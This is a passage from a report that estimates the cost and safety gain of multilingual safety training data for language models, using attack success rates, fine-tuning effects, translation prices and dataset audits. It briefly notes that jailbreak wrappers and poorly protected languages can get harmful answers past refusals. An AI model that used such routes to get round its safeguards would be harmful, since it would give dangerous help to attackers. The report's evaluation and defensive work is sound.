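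A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to each prompt after a simulation showed that collecting only one would miss most of the consistent differences between models. In low-resource languages, the tested models were more likely to answer the same prompt safely on one attempt and unsafely on another. Repeated answers reduce this noise, but more prompts are still needed to learn how models respond to other scenarios.

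A native speaker who spent 45 seconds on each of 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts would need ten hours to read them, not counting corrections. If the model answered each prompt ten times, the judge would have to assess 8,000 answers for every version of the model.

### Deciding where data are needed

Zhang and colleagues' results show why a developer should run tests before buying the most safety data for the languages with the least text online. Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages on 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They tested most models at several settings for the randomness of the answers, for a total of 61 configurations and 1.9 million responses.

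In 22 of the 61 configurations, the attack success rate was highest in English. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, whose average rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A check for poor comprehension, which could have explained the low Bengali rate, found that Grok failed to understand only 2.2% of the prompts, and English remained 6 to 9 points less safe than the low-resource languages. OpenAI's GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

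The 22 figure exaggerates how common the reversal is, because configurations of the same model behave alike. If each model is counted once, English was the least safe language in 6 of 16. The 22 also include all four DeepSeek configurations, but their overall rates were only about 3%, so the differences between languages may matter little in practice. The pattern also appeared on XSafety in 22 of 53 configurations, including eight GPT ones. Nobody has established the cause, and the study didn't include open models. For a model like Grok, though, spending the next part of the budget on Bengali refusals would not address the largest gap.

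Averages also don't show which prompts cause the trouble. Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates a student's ability and a question's difficulty together. They model the probability that model *j* answers prompt *i* safely in language *L* as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

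Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. α describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

For a model with θ = 1 and a prompt with β = 0 and α = 2, with δ set to zero, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If the target language has γ = 0.2, the probability falls to 83%, and if this particular prompt also has τ = 0.6, it falls to 60%. Most of the drop then comes from the prompt, so someone should look at it before ordering hundreds of new examples in the language.

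Prompts about theft and weapons were among those with the largest extra difficulty, and large gaps were most frequent in Javanese and Swahili. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall, but six severe mistranslations, including the one about the car, were among the prompts with the largest gaps. Native speakers reviewed 30 flawlessly translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or a US Social Security number.

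Each cause needs a different fix. A mistranslated test prompt needs correcting, which costs far less than making training data, and a foreign reference needs replacing with a local equivalent. If a native speaker finds nothing wrong with the prompt and the model still answers it unsafely, that type of harm is a good candidate for new safety examples in that language. Zhang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on such prompts, but they haven't tested whether it works. A developer who did this would need to keep those exact prompts out of later tests.

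### Fine-tuning after the safety training

Test results hold only for the version of a model that was tested. Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, and fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken its refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, shows that this happens unevenly. The researchers generated 1,000 harmless English examples and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on one language at a time and evaluated 357 models, including repeats and variations in the training settings.

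The models were tested on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful prompts. Native speakers read every translated prompt and rewrote those whose meaning had changed. The table shows the share of prompts that the three smallest models complied with before and after one training pass through the harmless data.

| Model | Fine-tuning language | English prompts, before | After | Prompts in the fine-tuning language, before | After |
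|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | – | – |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
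| | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

After Hindi fine-tuning, Llama complied with fewer harmful prompts in Hindi but more in English, so it would have looked safer if tested only in Hindi. English fine-tuning barely changed the English results of the larger Gemma 3 4B, but Portuguese fine-tuning made it comply with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese. Qwen3 0.6B complied with fewer harmful prompts, but it also became less willing to answer harmless requests, so it may have deteriorated rather than become safer.

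The main experiments used fairly aggressive training settings. With gentler settings, Portuguese fine-tuning raised Gemma 3 1B's compliance in Portuguese to 42.5% instead of 60.3%, still more than double the original rate. A small check in English and Hindi also found changes in models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B complied more often with harmful English prompts, while two Qwen models complied less often. The Irish and Tagalog results are the least reliable, because the researchers translated the answers into English for judging and, in a sample, only 74% of the translations kept their meaning.

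A developer can't predict from the fine-tuning language alone where refusals will weaken, so each new version needs a test in English, in the fine-tuning language and in the other languages it will serve. If refusals have weakened, the developer can add safety examples to the fine-tuning data and train again, though the study didn't test this remedy. Native speakers don't have to recheck the prompts for each version, but the model has to answer them again and the judge has to label the new answers. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* describes a method that reduces this recurring cost by choosing the most informative prompts for each model as the test proceeds. On some safety tests, the method cut the cost by at least 80% while ranking models in nearly the same order as the full tests. A developer can't locate a new weakness in one language from a ranking of models alone,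 so occasional full tests would still be necessary.

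## What each source costs for one language, set against its safety gain

Every source requires testing in the target language, including English-only training. A developer who also wants training data in that language has to pay for candidate examples and for people to check them. The cost for one language is

$$\text{cost} = n\left(\frac{c}{y} + \frac{r\,m\,w}{60}\right) + E$$

Here *n* is the number of usable examples, *c* is the cost of producing one candidate, and *y* is the yield. *r* is the average number of human checks per usable example, which is greater than 1 if several people check every example. *m* is the minutes per check, *w* is the hourly wage, and *E* is the cost of testing.

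Suppose each candidate costs 2 cents and half pass the automatic checks, so each usable example costs 4 cents. If a reviewer earning $30 an hour spends two minutes on one usable example in ten, review adds an average of 10 cents per example. A thousand usable examples then cost $140 before testing, including $100 to review only a tenth of them.

*c*/*y* overstates the cost for a developer who filters prompts before generating answers, as Krasnodębska and colleagues did, because rejected prompts never get answers. If the human checkers also reject examples, the developer pays more than the formula gives, to cover producing and checking replacements.

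A developer pays for the English examples and the pipeline (the code, instructions and filters) only once, however many languages it covers. At an assumed $100 an hour, 200 hours of engineering would cost $20,000, or $1,000 per language across 20 languages. Training on a few thousand pairs costs little by comparison, because an 8-billion-parameter model would need well under an hour on one processor at the speed assumed earlier for MSafeTemp.

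### What machines and people charge

| Service | Price in US dollars | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Google, standard machine translation | $20 per million characters of source text | Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing*, undated |
| Google, translation by a language model | $10 per million characters of input and $10 per million of output | Same page |
| Microsoft Azure, machine translation | $10 per million characters of source text | Turbo360's *AI Translator*, undated |
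| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million output tokens | CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*, 10 October 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 input, $4.50 output | Same page |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 input, $30 output | OpenAI's *API Pricing*, a version from before GPT-6 |

OpenAI charges half these token prices for batch jobs, according to CostBench. The most expensive model in the table costs at least 50 times as much as the cheapest, so the choice of generator affects *c* more than any discount does. A cheap model may also have a lower yield.

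The price of human work is harder to establish. XSafety's proofreading cost about 6 cents each time someone read a prompt. If each reading took 45 seconds, the company charged just under $5 an hour. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a human-made example in English at $1.30. That figure comes from a data collection described in 2022, for which Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers at least $60,000. This works out to between $1.30 and $1.55 per sample, depending on which sample count is used, and the paper takes the lower figure.

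Neither figure is a good guide to the pay of someone who can write careful answers about self-harm in Igbo, so the example below assumes $30 an hour for skilled native speakers, with $10 and $60 as alternatives, and 10 cents a word for professional translation. The $10 wage might suit a country with low pay, but work in a low-resource language isn't necessarily cheap, because qualified speakers may be scarce.

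### Why the same text costs more in some languages

Language model providers charge by the token, and the same text needs more tokens in some languages than in others. A tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, gets its vocabulary from a large text sample, and strings that are frequent in the sample become single tokens. Common English words are usually one token each, while words from a language with little text in the sample break into several. The script can also raise the count, because computers typically store an English letter as one byte and a Bengali or Amharic character as three. A tokenizer with few strings in those scripts may need several tokens for one character.

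Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measured the difference in token counts on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which have the same meaning in all 31 languages he compared. He divided the number of tokens in each language's version by the number in the English version to get the tokenization premium. The table gives some of his results for three tokenizers released in 2024, including OpenAI's o200k.

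| Language | OpenAI o200k | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 1.42 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Hindi | 1.53 | 5.15 | 2.97 |
| Bengali | 1.69 | 5.32 | 2.09 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | 4.24 | 4.49 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 3.83 | 7.69 |

The premium depends heavily on the tokenizer. Relative to English, Bengali needs about three times as many tokens with Qwen2.5 as with o200k, while Amharic needs fewer with Qwen2.5. The premium also depends on the type of text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports premiums of 1.56 for Bengali and 2.37 for Yoruba in texts for teaching programming, using GPT-4o's tokenizer. This independent check is useful because Câmara founded a company that develops language models and its own tokenizer.

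In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) found that languages with few speakers need many more tokens than English mainly if they use a non-Latin script. Shan, a language of Myanmar with its own script, needed 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Script isn't the only cause, since Yoruba also needs extra tokens even though it uses Latin letters. Roy and colleagues also point to accent marks and to how often a language appears in the tokenizer's training text.

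Google's standard translation service charges by the number of characters in the source text, so the premium doesn't affect it. Translating an English dataset into Amharic costs the same as translating it into Spanish. The cost of translating the dataset back into English to check it does depend on the language, because the source text is then in Amharic or Spanish. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites an earlier finding that charging by the character doesn't remove the disparity between languages.

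### The cost of 3,000 preference pairs

Suppose a developer wants 3,000 preference pairs in a language with a tokenization premium of 2. The prices for machine work are the real ones above, using Google's standard translation and GPT-5.4 mini. Everything else in this example is an assumption:

- An English pair has a prompt of 25 words, a preferred answer of 75 and a dispreferred answer of 100. That is about 1,200 characters or 270 English tokens, so 540 tokens in the target language.
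- To generate a pair and have two model judges assess it, the developer pays for about 3,200 input tokens and 1,140 output tokens.
- A native speaker needs two minutes to check a finished pair, or four to post-edit a translated one.
- A native speaker needs 20 minutes to write a prompt and a preferred answer. A model writes the dispreferred answer.
- A professional translates only the prompt and the preferred answer, and a machine translates the rest.

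The test uses 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, following the plan in the previous section. A native speaker spends ten hours reading the prompts and five checking the judge's labels, which costs $450. Translating the prompts and judging ten answers to each one, before and after training, adds about $30. So *E* is $480, not counting the computation to run the trained model.

| Source | *c* | *y* | *r* | *m* | Cost of data | With testing |
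|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English data only | – | – | – | – | $0 | $480 |
| Generation | $0.0075 | 50% | 10% | 2 | $350 | $830 |
| Machine translation | $0.026 | 80% | 10% | 2 | $400 | $880 |
| Machine translation with full post-editing | $0.024 | 100% | 100% | 4 | $6,070 | $6,550 |
| Professional translation | $10.01 | 100% | 10% | 2 | $30,330 | $30,810 |
| Native speakers write | $10.00 | 90% | 100% | 2 | $36,330 | $36,810 |

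For example, each usable generated pair costs $0.0075 / 0.5 = $0.015 to produce, and checking adds 0.1 × 2 × 30 / 60 = $0.10, so 3,000 pairs cost about $350. The *c* for machine translation includes the cost of a model judge, which the post-edited version doesn't need.

Generation and machine translation cost so little that testing is the largest expense for both, and the difference between their costs is too small to matter. Before testing, writing from scratch costs about 100 times as much as generation, and most of that is the writer's time.

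Published figures suggest that *c* is realistic for generation. Banerjee and colleagues paid 1 to 2 cents for each synthetic pair, including 32 judgements by a model. Qin and colleagues paid about 11 cents per pair for answers from GPT-4o, a more expensive model, assuming they used all 2,800 prompts in each of four languages.

The estimate for native writing is much less certain. If writers produced suitable pairs for $1.30 each, 3,000 pairs would cost $3,900, less than the table's figure for post-editing. That price came from English crowdwork, so a developer should time a pilot of 50 examples before relying on either figure.

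### Which assumptions change the order

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All totals include testing, and the cost of testing changes with the wage.

| Change | Generation | Machine translation | Post-editing | Professional translation | Native writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $830 | $880 | $6,550 | $30,810 | $36,810 |
| Yield falls to 4% for generation, 40% for machine translation and 60% for native writing | $1,340 | $980 | $6,550 | $30,810 | $53,480 |
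| One person checks every pair | $3,530 | $3,580 | $6,550 | $33,510 | $36,810 |
| Wage of $10 an hour | $330 | $380 | $2,250 | $30,310 | $12,290 |
| Wage of $60 an hour | $1,580 | $1,630 | $13,000 | $31,560 | $73,600 |

Generation costs more than machine translation if its yield falls below 23%, but even RefusEU's 4% yield adds only about $500 to the cost. A low yield matters more for native writing, because each rejected example still costs $10.

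Having native speakers write new examples costs the same as having English ones professionally translated if the writers earn about $25 an hour and translators charge 10 cents a word. At lower wages, native writing is cheaper if the translation rate stays the same. But translators' rates would probably fall with local wages too, so the developer should get quotes for both.

Among the cheap sources, the amount of human checking affects cost the most. If three people check every pair, generation and machine translation each cost about $9,500, more than having one person post-edit everything. Some projects check this much. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) generated about 2,000 English prompts for each of ten African languages, based on scenarios from the countries where people speak them. Three paid native speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe, and three assigned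 it to a category of harm.

That makes about 12,000 labels per language. Assuming each takes 30 seconds and labor costs $30 an hour, they would take 100 hours and cost $3,000. Google Translate would charge about $24 to translate the prompts and their answers at the lengths used in this example. People also reviewed the scenarios and the translations, so the full cost of checking would be higher.

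The tokenization premium adds little to the cost at this scale. Amharic's premium under o200k is 6.76, which would raise the cost of generating a pair from 0.75 cents to 1.5 cents and add less than $50 for 3,000 pairs. If the generated Amharic were so poor that a person had to check every pair, the checking would cost more than the extra tokens.

### Setting the costs beside the gains

A developer who already has English data needs to know how much safety each further purchase adds beyond what transfers from English. RefusEU allows a rough estimate. At this example's prices and a yield of 4%, generating RefusEU's 2,889 pairs for one language would cost about $540 without human checks.

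| Model and language | ASR after English data only | ASR after all 12 languages | Extra safety gain | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, Slovenian | 19.8% | 1.5% | 18.3 points | $30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Italian | 3.7% | 0.9% | 2.8 points | $190 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Spanish | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2 points | $2,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Slovak | 3.6% | 9.2% | −5.6 points | No gain |

The table shows each language's whole gain as coming from its own pairs, although RefusEU's design makes this impossible to confirm. Even so, $540 per language produces a large gain in Slovenian and almost none in Spanish. The developer can see this difference before spending anything by testing the English-trained model in each language.

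The same data can also have very different effects in different models. For each training method, the table shows Qin and colleagues' estimate of the cost of GPT-4o's answers, divided by the fall in average ASR across ten languages on MultiJail. SDRRL translates a model's own English answers and trains the model on the translations.

| Method | Cost of answers | Llama 3 8B, gain | Cost per point | Qwen3 8B, gain | Cost per point |
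|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDRRL | $450 | 8.6 points | $50 | 7.5 points | $60 |
| SFT | $650 | 12.7 points | $50 | 4.6 points | $140 |
| DPO | $1,200 | 12.8 points | $90 | 2.2 points | $560 |
| MPO | $1,200 | 9.4 points | $130 | 9.2 points | $130 |

DPO costs less than MPO per point of safety gain with Llama, but four times as much with Qwen3. SFT made a third model, Llama 2, less safe, so it has no meaningful cost per point there. A published cost per point is therefore a poor guide to the cost for a model that wasn't in the experiment. These figures exclude the cost of the prompts.

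Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. At this example's prices, Zhao and colleagues' 100 machine-translated pairs in each of six languages would cost about $14, and MPO's average safety gain was 26 points. Suzuki and colleagues' 1,464 handwritten Japanese pairs would cost about $17,700, and their model's safety gain was 29 points. On these figures, translation costs about a thousand times less per point of safety gain. But the studies used different models, languages and tests, and the Japanese writers supplied answers about local law that no translation would have contained.

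### When cost per point misleads

A model can't gain more points than its starting attack success rate. On the HarmBench prompts of Neuwinger and colleagues, Apertus 1.5 8B gave unsafe answers to 2.3% before further training and 1.3% afterwards, a gain of one point. Olmo 3 7B gained 18.6 points from the same corpus. If the data cost the same for both, each point cost about 19 times as much with Apertus. Cost per point doesn't include two other changes in Apertus. Over-refusal fell from 23.2% to 6.0%, so the training was still useful, but the model's score on the GSM8K mathematics test also fell, from 80.2 to 72.4.

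The safety gain also depends on how many people are affected. A one-percentage-point drop in the rate of unsafe answers prevents 1,000 of them a year in a language where the model receives 100,000 harmful prompts annually, but only 10 in a language where it receives 1,000. A developer with usage data can divide the cost by the number of unsafe answers prevented, giving more weight to the dangerous ones. This measure favours languages with many users, so it shouldn't be the only basis for deciding who gets protection.

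Translated tests favour translated training data because they contain only global prompts. In an invented example, a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of both global and local harmful prompts. Translated data lowers these rates to 5% for global prompts and 15% for local ones, while native data lowers them to 8% and 6%. A translated test would therefore show a gain of 15 points for translated data and 12 for native data. If half of the harmful prompts in real use concern local harms, the gains are 10 and 13 points, and native data is the safer choice. A developer can measure the real gains by reporting results for global and local prompts separately.

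Safety training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Olmo's safety improved by 18.6 points, but its over-refusal rose by 17 points. If it received ten harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones for every harmful prompt, the training would cause about nine needless refusals for each unsafe answer it prevented. This estimate excludes any loss of helpfulness of the kind Yoon and colleagues measured.

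A developer can avoid much of this by setting limits before comparing prices. For example, a source might qualify only if the ASR stays below 3% on both global and local prompts, over-refusal rises by no more than 2 points, and general ability doesn't fall noticeably. The developer would then choose the cheapest source that meets all the limits. SFT on Llama 3 would not qualify despite its low cost per point, because it damages the model's general ability.

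### What equal budgets would buy

The fairest comparison would spend the same amount on each source and train the same model separately on each resulting dataset. No such experiment appears to exist for multilingual safety data. The closest one, by Banerjee and colleagues, compared human and synthetic preference data in English for two ordinary tasks, giving helpful answers and summarizing posts.

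The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using SFT and then DPO, on budgets from $100 to $1,000, plus a $13,000 budget for human data. At their prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones for the helpfulness task. A model judge then compared each trained model's answers with reference answers.

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, and adding more then helped little or did harm. Human data never beat synthetic data at the same budget, but at $13,000 the best human dataset for helpfulness overtook the best synthetic result in two of the three models. In summarization, human data didn't catch up in any of the models. Splitting $13,000 between the two didn't beat the better single source.

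Training on a small human dataset could make a model worse. Qwen2.5 7B beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, 20% after training on 230 human examples, and 53% after training on 12,000.

These results support starting with cheap data, but they may not carry over to safety. In the multilingual experiments, 100 pairs per language were enough to change how often a model refused, so a developer may not need the thousands of human examples that these tasks required. An English-speaking generator can also recognize a good summary, but it may not recognize which question about a local dispute is dangerous. The study applies the same $1.30 price to every human dataset, although researchers collected them in different ways. If the real price was higher, human data would be even less cost-effective.

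An experiment could start with one model that refuses reliably in English and three languages, such as Spanish, Bengali and Yoruba. For each language, the researchers would spend $1,000, $5,000 and $20,000 on each source. At the prices in the worked example, $5,000 buys about 43,000 generated pairs, 38,000 machine-translated ones, 2,500 post-edited ones or 410 written by native speakers. Since tens of thousands of similar refusals may add little, the researchers should also be able to spend part of each cheap source's budget on more checking.

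One group of models would train on additional English data bought with the same budget, to measure how much safety improves through transfer from English alone. All models should train for the same number of steps, with several runs per source to show how much results vary by chance. The tests would need prompts written by native speakers who did not work on the training data, translated prompts, and harmless prompts that resemble both kinds. Native speakers would also have to judge a sample of the answers. If data written by native speakers did better than machine-translated data only on local prompts, a developer could pay for native writing for those prompts and use machine translation for the rest.

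## How many languages a developer can cover

At the prices in the preceding section, generated data and tests for 50 languages would cost about $41,500, only slightly more than having native speakers write the data for one language. A developer on a modest budget could therefore claim to cover 50 languages, but how much protection that claim implies depends on what the developer has done in each language.

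### Four meanings of coverage

When a developer says a model covers a language, they may mean that the model can use it, that safety data exist in it, that someone has tested the model's safety in it, or that native speakers have checked the result. The number of languages covered can differ greatly depending on which meaning is used, even for one model.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the second generation of the open Swiss models in *Apertus 1.5*. It continues from the first generation, which was trained on text in over 1,000 languages. Supervised fine-tuning then used about 958,000 multilingual examples but only 13,765 from a dedicated safety dataset, or 0.4% of the text examples. The researchers explain how they used models to rewrite and check the safety answers, but they don't break that dataset down by language. Finally, they aligned the 8B model with the project's published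 charter of values, using 8,354 prompts from an English safety dataset.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't give the number of languages in the training text. It includes speech recognition results for 12 languages, but its safety section names no languages. Google DeepMind reports "minimal policy violations" and few unjustified refusals in its tests, but readers can't tell whether these results hold for Hindi as well as English.

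Neuwinger and colleagues tested one model from each family in many languages, which allows a fuller comparison.

| Claim | Apertus 1.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can use the language | Over 1,000 languages in pretraining | No count of text languages in the technical report |
| Safety data exist in it | No language breakdown for the main safety set, English for the charter prompts | No languages named in the technical report |
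| Someone has tested safety in it | 60 languages (8B model, Neuwinger and colleagues) | 60 languages (31B model, Neuwinger and colleagues) |
| Native or fluent speakers have checked the result | Prompts in 11 languages, no answers | Prompts in 11 languages, no answers |

The last two rows both describe this study. All three of its researchers also worked on Apertus, so it isn't an independent test of that model.

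Testing in English can't replace testing in other languages. In the same study, Olmo 3.1 32B gave no unsafe answers to the 200 original English prompts from HarmBench but answered 13.7% of the translated versions unsafely. Llama 3.3 70B was less safe in English, with 13.0% unsafe answers compared with 5.3% in translation. Gemma 4 31B was less safe in English on the HarmBench prompts (6.5% compared with 4.2%) but safer in English on the other set (0.8% compared with 3.2%).

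Developers who report safety testing should also specify the kind of attack they tested. Apertus 1.5 8B answered 1.8% of the localized HarmBench prompts unsafely. When the researchers wrapped such prompts in standard jailbreak texts, which are meant to make a model ignore its rules, the rate was 24.6%. Qwen3.5-27B answered fewer than 0.1% of the wrapped prompts unsafely. A developer who tested only direct requests would have seen little difference between the two models.

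### An audit of Hausa, Swahili and French

The languages listed for a dataset can mislead in the same way. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined datasets one language at a time, using Hausa, Swahili and French to represent low-, middle- and high-resource languages.

For each slice, they filled in the same 31 fields, including who wrote the items, how many there are, whether native speakers reviewed them and whether anyone can download them. They checked the answers against the methods and tables in the original paper and, where they could, against the released files. They then rated each slice, from none to severe, for six kinds of gap: the origin of the text, agreement between annotators, access, harm categories, reuse of text from other datasets, and measured quality.

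The audit has no pass mark, so there is no count of slices that passed. The 25 slices come from 21 resources, because four of them each cover two of the three languages. One of the 21 is a new test of existing prompts, which leaves 20 datasets. Onuoha and colleagues write that they dropped NaijaOffens, a Hausa dataset that its developers announced but never released, yet their tables still include it. Without it, the audit would cover 24 slices and 19 datasets. The table below keeps their published counts.

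| | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Slices written by native speakers or collected in the language | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Slices with a published figure for agreement between annotators | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Harm categories with native material, out of six | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Categories without native material | Self-harm, extremism, sexual content, misinformation | Self-harm, sexual content | Extremism, misinformation |

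Only six of the 25 slices have a published agreement figure for their language. French has the fewest of these figures, so a large supply of data doesn't guarantee that anyone has verified it. Agreement was fairly high in Hausa, with kappas of 0.66 and 0.75. The lowest kappa, 0.13, came from a Swahili slice in which local fact-checkers graded how extreme a passage was. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the grades didn't match distinctions the fact-checkers would naturally make.

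Item counts can mislead as much as language counts. The paper behind *TukaBench*, a set of jailbreak prompts in African languages, describes 986 prompts in Hausa, but the auditors found only 300 in the release. One Swahili dataset has 101,014 labelled items, all from three older collections. Some tweets appear in four of the audited datasets under different labels, so a developer who added up the Swahili items would count them several times.

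The auditors found no self-harm material in Hausa, translated or native. Safety datasets do exist in Hausa, but a developer using them would have no example of how to answer a Hausa speaker who is thinking about suicide. Most slices contain labelled posts or prompts without responses, which suit classifiers and tests. The two that pair prompts with responses are in French, and both come from projects that train classifiers.

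Onuoha and colleagues conclude that a language's level of resources explains only some of the gaps. Problems with origin and access grow worse from French to Swahili to Hausa, but agreement is worst in Swahili. Local researchers collected tweets about an election, so Swahili has native data on political misinformation, which French lacks.

In the audit, one person rated each slice, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how far a second person would have agreed. They found the datasets by following citations and searching, so they may have missed some. Three languages are also too few to establish a general pattern.

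### What limits coverage besides money

Some languages lack the people or tools that a developer would need to hire or buy. Under the preceding section's assumptions, native speakers need about 1,200 hours to write and check 3,000 preference pairs, or 30 weeks of full-time work for one person. The developer can divide this among 20 people if the language has many qualified speakers, but if it has few, the same two or three people may have to write the examples, label them and check the test, leaving nobody to review their work independently.

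Onuoha and colleagues also describe a project that did not measure agreement between annotators, in order to limit their exposure to abusive material. They consider the reason defensible but point out that the languages with the fewest annotators end up with the least verified data as a result.

Translation quality can vary within a language as well as between languages. UbuntuGuard required translations to score at least 70 on an automatic quality check. Swahili policies and Hausa dialogues both scored 93.3, but Hausa policies scored 66.4. A developer who checks translations of short prompts therefore can't assume that longer or more formal answers are translated equally well.

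Model judges can be unreliable in widely spoken languages too. In *TukaBench*, the judge agreed with people on 69.4% of the Hausa answers. In a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, model judges differed most from human judges in Swahili, Telugu and Hindi, and Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers. A developer can have people judge the answers instead. At one minute per answer, judging 800 answers before training and 800 afterwards would take 27 hours and add about $800 per language, more than the whole test costs with a model judge.

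The model's command of the language sets another limit. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual raters to score translations by Apertus 1.5 8B from 0 to 100. Translations from English scored 95.0 in Croatian, 69.5 in Hindi and 34.2 in Bernese German. Pretraining on some text in a language evidently doesn't ensure that a model can write it well, and a model that writes Bernese German badly will also give worse advice in it.

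Developers can sometimes improve a model's command of a language with a modest amount of data. Romansh, a Swiss national language, has six varieties that earlier models tended to mix up. Xu and colleagues machine-translated 5,000 texts in each variety into German and trained the new models to translate them back. A new model scored 77.1 on translation into Sursilvan, one of the varieties, compared with 51.8 for the previous 8B model. The two models differ in other ways, so the extra examples may not account for the whole improvement. For a language like this, a developer may have to teach the model to write it before safety examples can help much.

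### Choosing languages

A developer who can't afford to treat every language equally has to rank them, and the obvious ranking is by number of users. If unsafe answers are equally common and equally harmful in every language, the same spending protects ten times as many people in a language with ten times as many users. Developers already know how many users each language has, and ranking by that number leaves little room for favouritism or lobbying.

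Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, argue that this rule, which they say most online platforms follow, deepens existing exclusion and neglects small communities at high risk. People may also avoid a model because it works badly in their language. Allocating spending by current use would then keep the model bad in that language and its user numbers low.

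They propose ranking communities by risk:

$$R = f(\text{Vulnerability}, \text{Service Impact})$$

Vulnerability covers social instability, conflict and a high share of young users. Service impact covers how much people rely on the platform and how poorly its AI works in their language. For the communities at highest risk, Mukherjee and Mathew recommend inexpensive measures, such as short annotation sessions in which local speakers produce small fine-tuning datasets. They warn that machine translation can appear to cover a language while missing context and idiom.

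Their proposal concerns content moderation on platforms, but a model developer could use the same two factors. The main difficulty is that they don't specify the function *f*, so two developers could agree that a community is in a conflict and still disagree about how much weight to give the conflict relative to a larger community's needs.

The preceding section suggested counting the unsafe answers that training prevents and weighting them by danger. This already covers most of what Mukherjee and Mathew want to measure, so the remaining dispute over user numbers is whether people who are already badly served deserve extra weight.

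In an invented example where the rules give different results, language C is spoken by a community in a civil war, and the developer judges that an unsafe answer there would do five times as much damage as elsewhere.

| Language | Harmful prompts a year | ASR | Expected fall after training | Unsafe answers prevented | Weighted by damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 2% | 1 point | 1,000 | 1,000 |
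| B | 10,000 | 20% | 15 points | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| C | 2,000 | 25% | 20 points | 400 | 2,000 |

A developer who ranks languages by use would start with language A. One who ranks them by the number of unsafe answers prevented would start with B, and one who also weights those answers by the damage they would do would start with C. C ranks above B only if an unsafe answer in C is at least 3.75 times as damaging as one in B, so a developer who uses such weights should publish them.

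Ranking by measured weakness would also put C first. The risk of deliberate misuse supports this rule more strongly than averages over users do. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can use a translation program to ask in C, and Neuwinger and colleagues describe poorly protected languages as an easy way in for attackers. For dangerous knowledge of this kind, the weakest language matters to everyone, however few people use it. For answers about self-harm or local law, the people at risk are mainly the language's own speakers, so their number and circumstances should count for more.

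Relatedness to a language already covered is a reasonable guide to which languages might need no data of their own, but a developer needs to test a language before lowering its priority. Suppose B has a close relative in the training data and B's ASR has already dropped to 5%. If more data would lower it by only 3 points, preventing 300 unsafe answers a year, B would fall to last place. The test is necessary because some related languages in RefusEU helped each other much less than English helped them.

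### A budget for 50 languages

Suppose a developer has $250,000, a model trained on English safety data, and 50 other languages to cover. The pipeline costs $20,000, as assumed earlier, which leaves $230,000. The next table lists four ways to handle a language, using the preceding section's unit costs and a wage of $30 an hour. Each option includes the same $480 test.

| Treatment | Cost per language | Native speakers' time |
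|---|---|---|
| Transfer from English, with testing | $480 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 generated pairs, 300 of them checked by a native speaker | $830 | 25 hours |
| 300 pairs written by native speakers and 2,700 generated pairs | $4,420 | 145 hours |
| 3,000 pairs written by native speakers | $36,810 | 1,226 hours |

The mixed treatment follows the earlier suggestion of about 300 native-written prompts as seeds. Its price assumes that a native speaker checks every native-written pair and a tenth of the generated ones. The developer could combine the treatments in several ways:

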